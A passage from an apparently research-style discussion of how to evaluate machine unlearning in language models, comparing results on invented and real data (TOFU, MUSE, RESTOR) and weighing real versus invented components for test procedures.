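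They then trained a new model on data in which the second property always had the same value as the first, either 0 or 1. When they used full fine-tuning to make the model forget the first property, it still gave the second correctly in almost every case, so anyone could infer the forgotten value. Using LoRA instead removed more of the second property. Whether a related fact survived therefore depended partly on the fine-tuning method, which has nothing to do with the fact itself.

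A third set of data contained facts that follow from others, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing or removing Mary's employer had practically no effect on the town that the model gave for her. The model also seems to have memorised many of the towns separately during training instead of working them out from the employers. The list of companies and their towns would take only about 41,000 bits to store, and each person's town follows from that list and their employer. Yet the model could learn these facts accurately for only about 80,000 people, a third fewer than in the simplest data. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained five times as long on 120,000 people, accuracy reached only 85% for employers and 88% for towns.

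Training from scratch makes the source of every fact certain, but only very small models are cheap enough to train for many such experiments. A very small model may memorise what a large one would infer. If it learned an invented procedure from worked examples, it might store a collection of cases rather than a general method, and removing those cases would be a poor guide to removing a method from a frontier model. Iofinova and Alistarh describe this trade-off as giving up realism for precise measurement.

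### Would the results carry over?

Unlearning methods can behave very differently on invented facts and on real texts. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the same methods on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table shows how much useful knowledge remained. The TOFU scores run from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so scores can be compared only within a column.

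| Method | TOFU | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.46 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.56 | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.52 | 44.4 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 0.62 | 42.0 | 60.8 |

NPO without a retain set did slightly less damage on TOFU than NPO with one, but it destroyed everything the test measured on the news articles and books. A developer who chose a method by its TOFU score could therefore make a serious mistake.

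Whether the material is invented or real does not fully explain the difference in results, because the news articles and books are also much longer than TOFU's answers, and the researchers used different settings for each benchmark. The models learned both the MUSE texts and TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. The results therefore show that the kind of text can change which method works best, but they leave open how much more would change with know-how from the original training.

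Another experiment comes closer to real knowledge because it begins with facts the model already has. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which Llama 3 8B could recall about 66%. The researchers corrupted this knowledge by training the model on 3,000 passages of false statements, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then made it unlearn the passages. A successful method should bring back the correct answers, since the model would give them if it had never been trained on the passages. The model from before the false training serves as the oracle.

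In some versions, the researchers mixed the false statements with unrelated true ones. To their surprise, this did more harm than the false statements alone. For five of the people, they also tried a rougher corruption, replacing common names in ordinary Wikipedia passages, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from its predictions before unlearning.

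| Training that spoiled the facts | Before | After | Gradient ascent | KL method | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 65.8 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| False statements with much unrelated text | 65.8 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |
| Wikipedia passages with swapped names | 67.3 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 31.2 |

NPO almost completely restored the facts in a model trained on false statements, without being given the correct answers, but it did not help when the names had been swapped. The model and methods were the same in both cases, and both kinds of corruption were artificial. Since the result did not carry over even between these two cases, it would be rash to assume that results from an invented procedure apply to a real one.

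The text in the forget set also mattered. In one version, using the KL method on the full passages left the model with 42% correct answers, while using it on the false statements alone left it with 58%. The same change improved the result for gradient ascent from 35% to 48% and hardly affected the result for NPO.

Rezaei and colleagues also show why a test should compare the unlearned model with its earlier state as well as check that the target is gone. In the same version, they looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly before the false training but not after it. NPO removed 94% of the false answers and gradient ascent removed 88%, but NPO restored the correct answer to 73% of these questions and gradient ascent to only 21%. Gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. It also ruined 32% of the correct answers that had survived the false training, compared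 with 4% for NPO. For an invented procedure, the equivalent would be to check that the model recalls the component facts as reliably as it did before it learned the procedure.

NPO may work somewhat less well on real knowledge than its success here suggests. The false training and the unlearning both used LoRA with similar settings, so the unlearning could change exactly the weights that the false training had changed. Rezaei and colleagues did this on purpose, to see whether restoration was possible at all. Nobody can confine a model's real knowledge of cooking or programming to such a small, known set of changes.

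### Real or invented components

Even if all four premises held, a tester would have to decide which component facts the invented procedure should use, and both choices cause problems.

An invented procedure might be a new way of baking bread with ordinary flour and yeast. The model already knows facts about these ingredients from its original training, and those facts have many other uses, so testing whether they survive the procedure's removal would be realistic. But the model might work out much of the procedure from these facts even after perfect removal. Comparing it with an oracle, a model never trained on the procedure, could reveal this, though the test would be less sensitive.

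A tester could make the procedure's steps arbitrary so that the model can't derive them, for example by requiring the baker to ring a bell before the second kneading. But the steps of a real procedure usually have reasons that connect them to the component facts, so a method that cleanly removed arbitrary steps might fail on a recipe whose steps make sense.

Yang's experiment would make the algorithm harder to derive by also removing its building blocks. But some of those building blocks are component facts, so the experiment could not test whether the model keeps them.

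The other choice is to invent the components too. For example, the bread might contain an imaginary grain that rises only in the dark. A model could not derive the procedure without knowing this, and the tester would know exactly where the model had learned it. But the tester would have to teach the model about the grain, probably in the same round of training as the procedure, so the facts would be as artificial as the procedure.

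The invented facts may not be proper component facts, because the imaginary grain has only the uses that the tester writes down. The tester also decides how many wordings the model sees and whether the facts share passages with the steps. Wu and colleagues found that these decisions changed how selective unlearning was. A good result might show only that the tester had taught the facts and the procedure separately.

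Invented components could also mislead a test of recombination. The model that Iofinova and Alistarh trained learned where people worked and where each company was, but it did not seem to combine these facts. If a similar model failed to rebuild an invented procedure from invented facts, it might be because the model rarely combines facts at all. A large model with real knowledge of baking might easily rebuild a comparable procedure.
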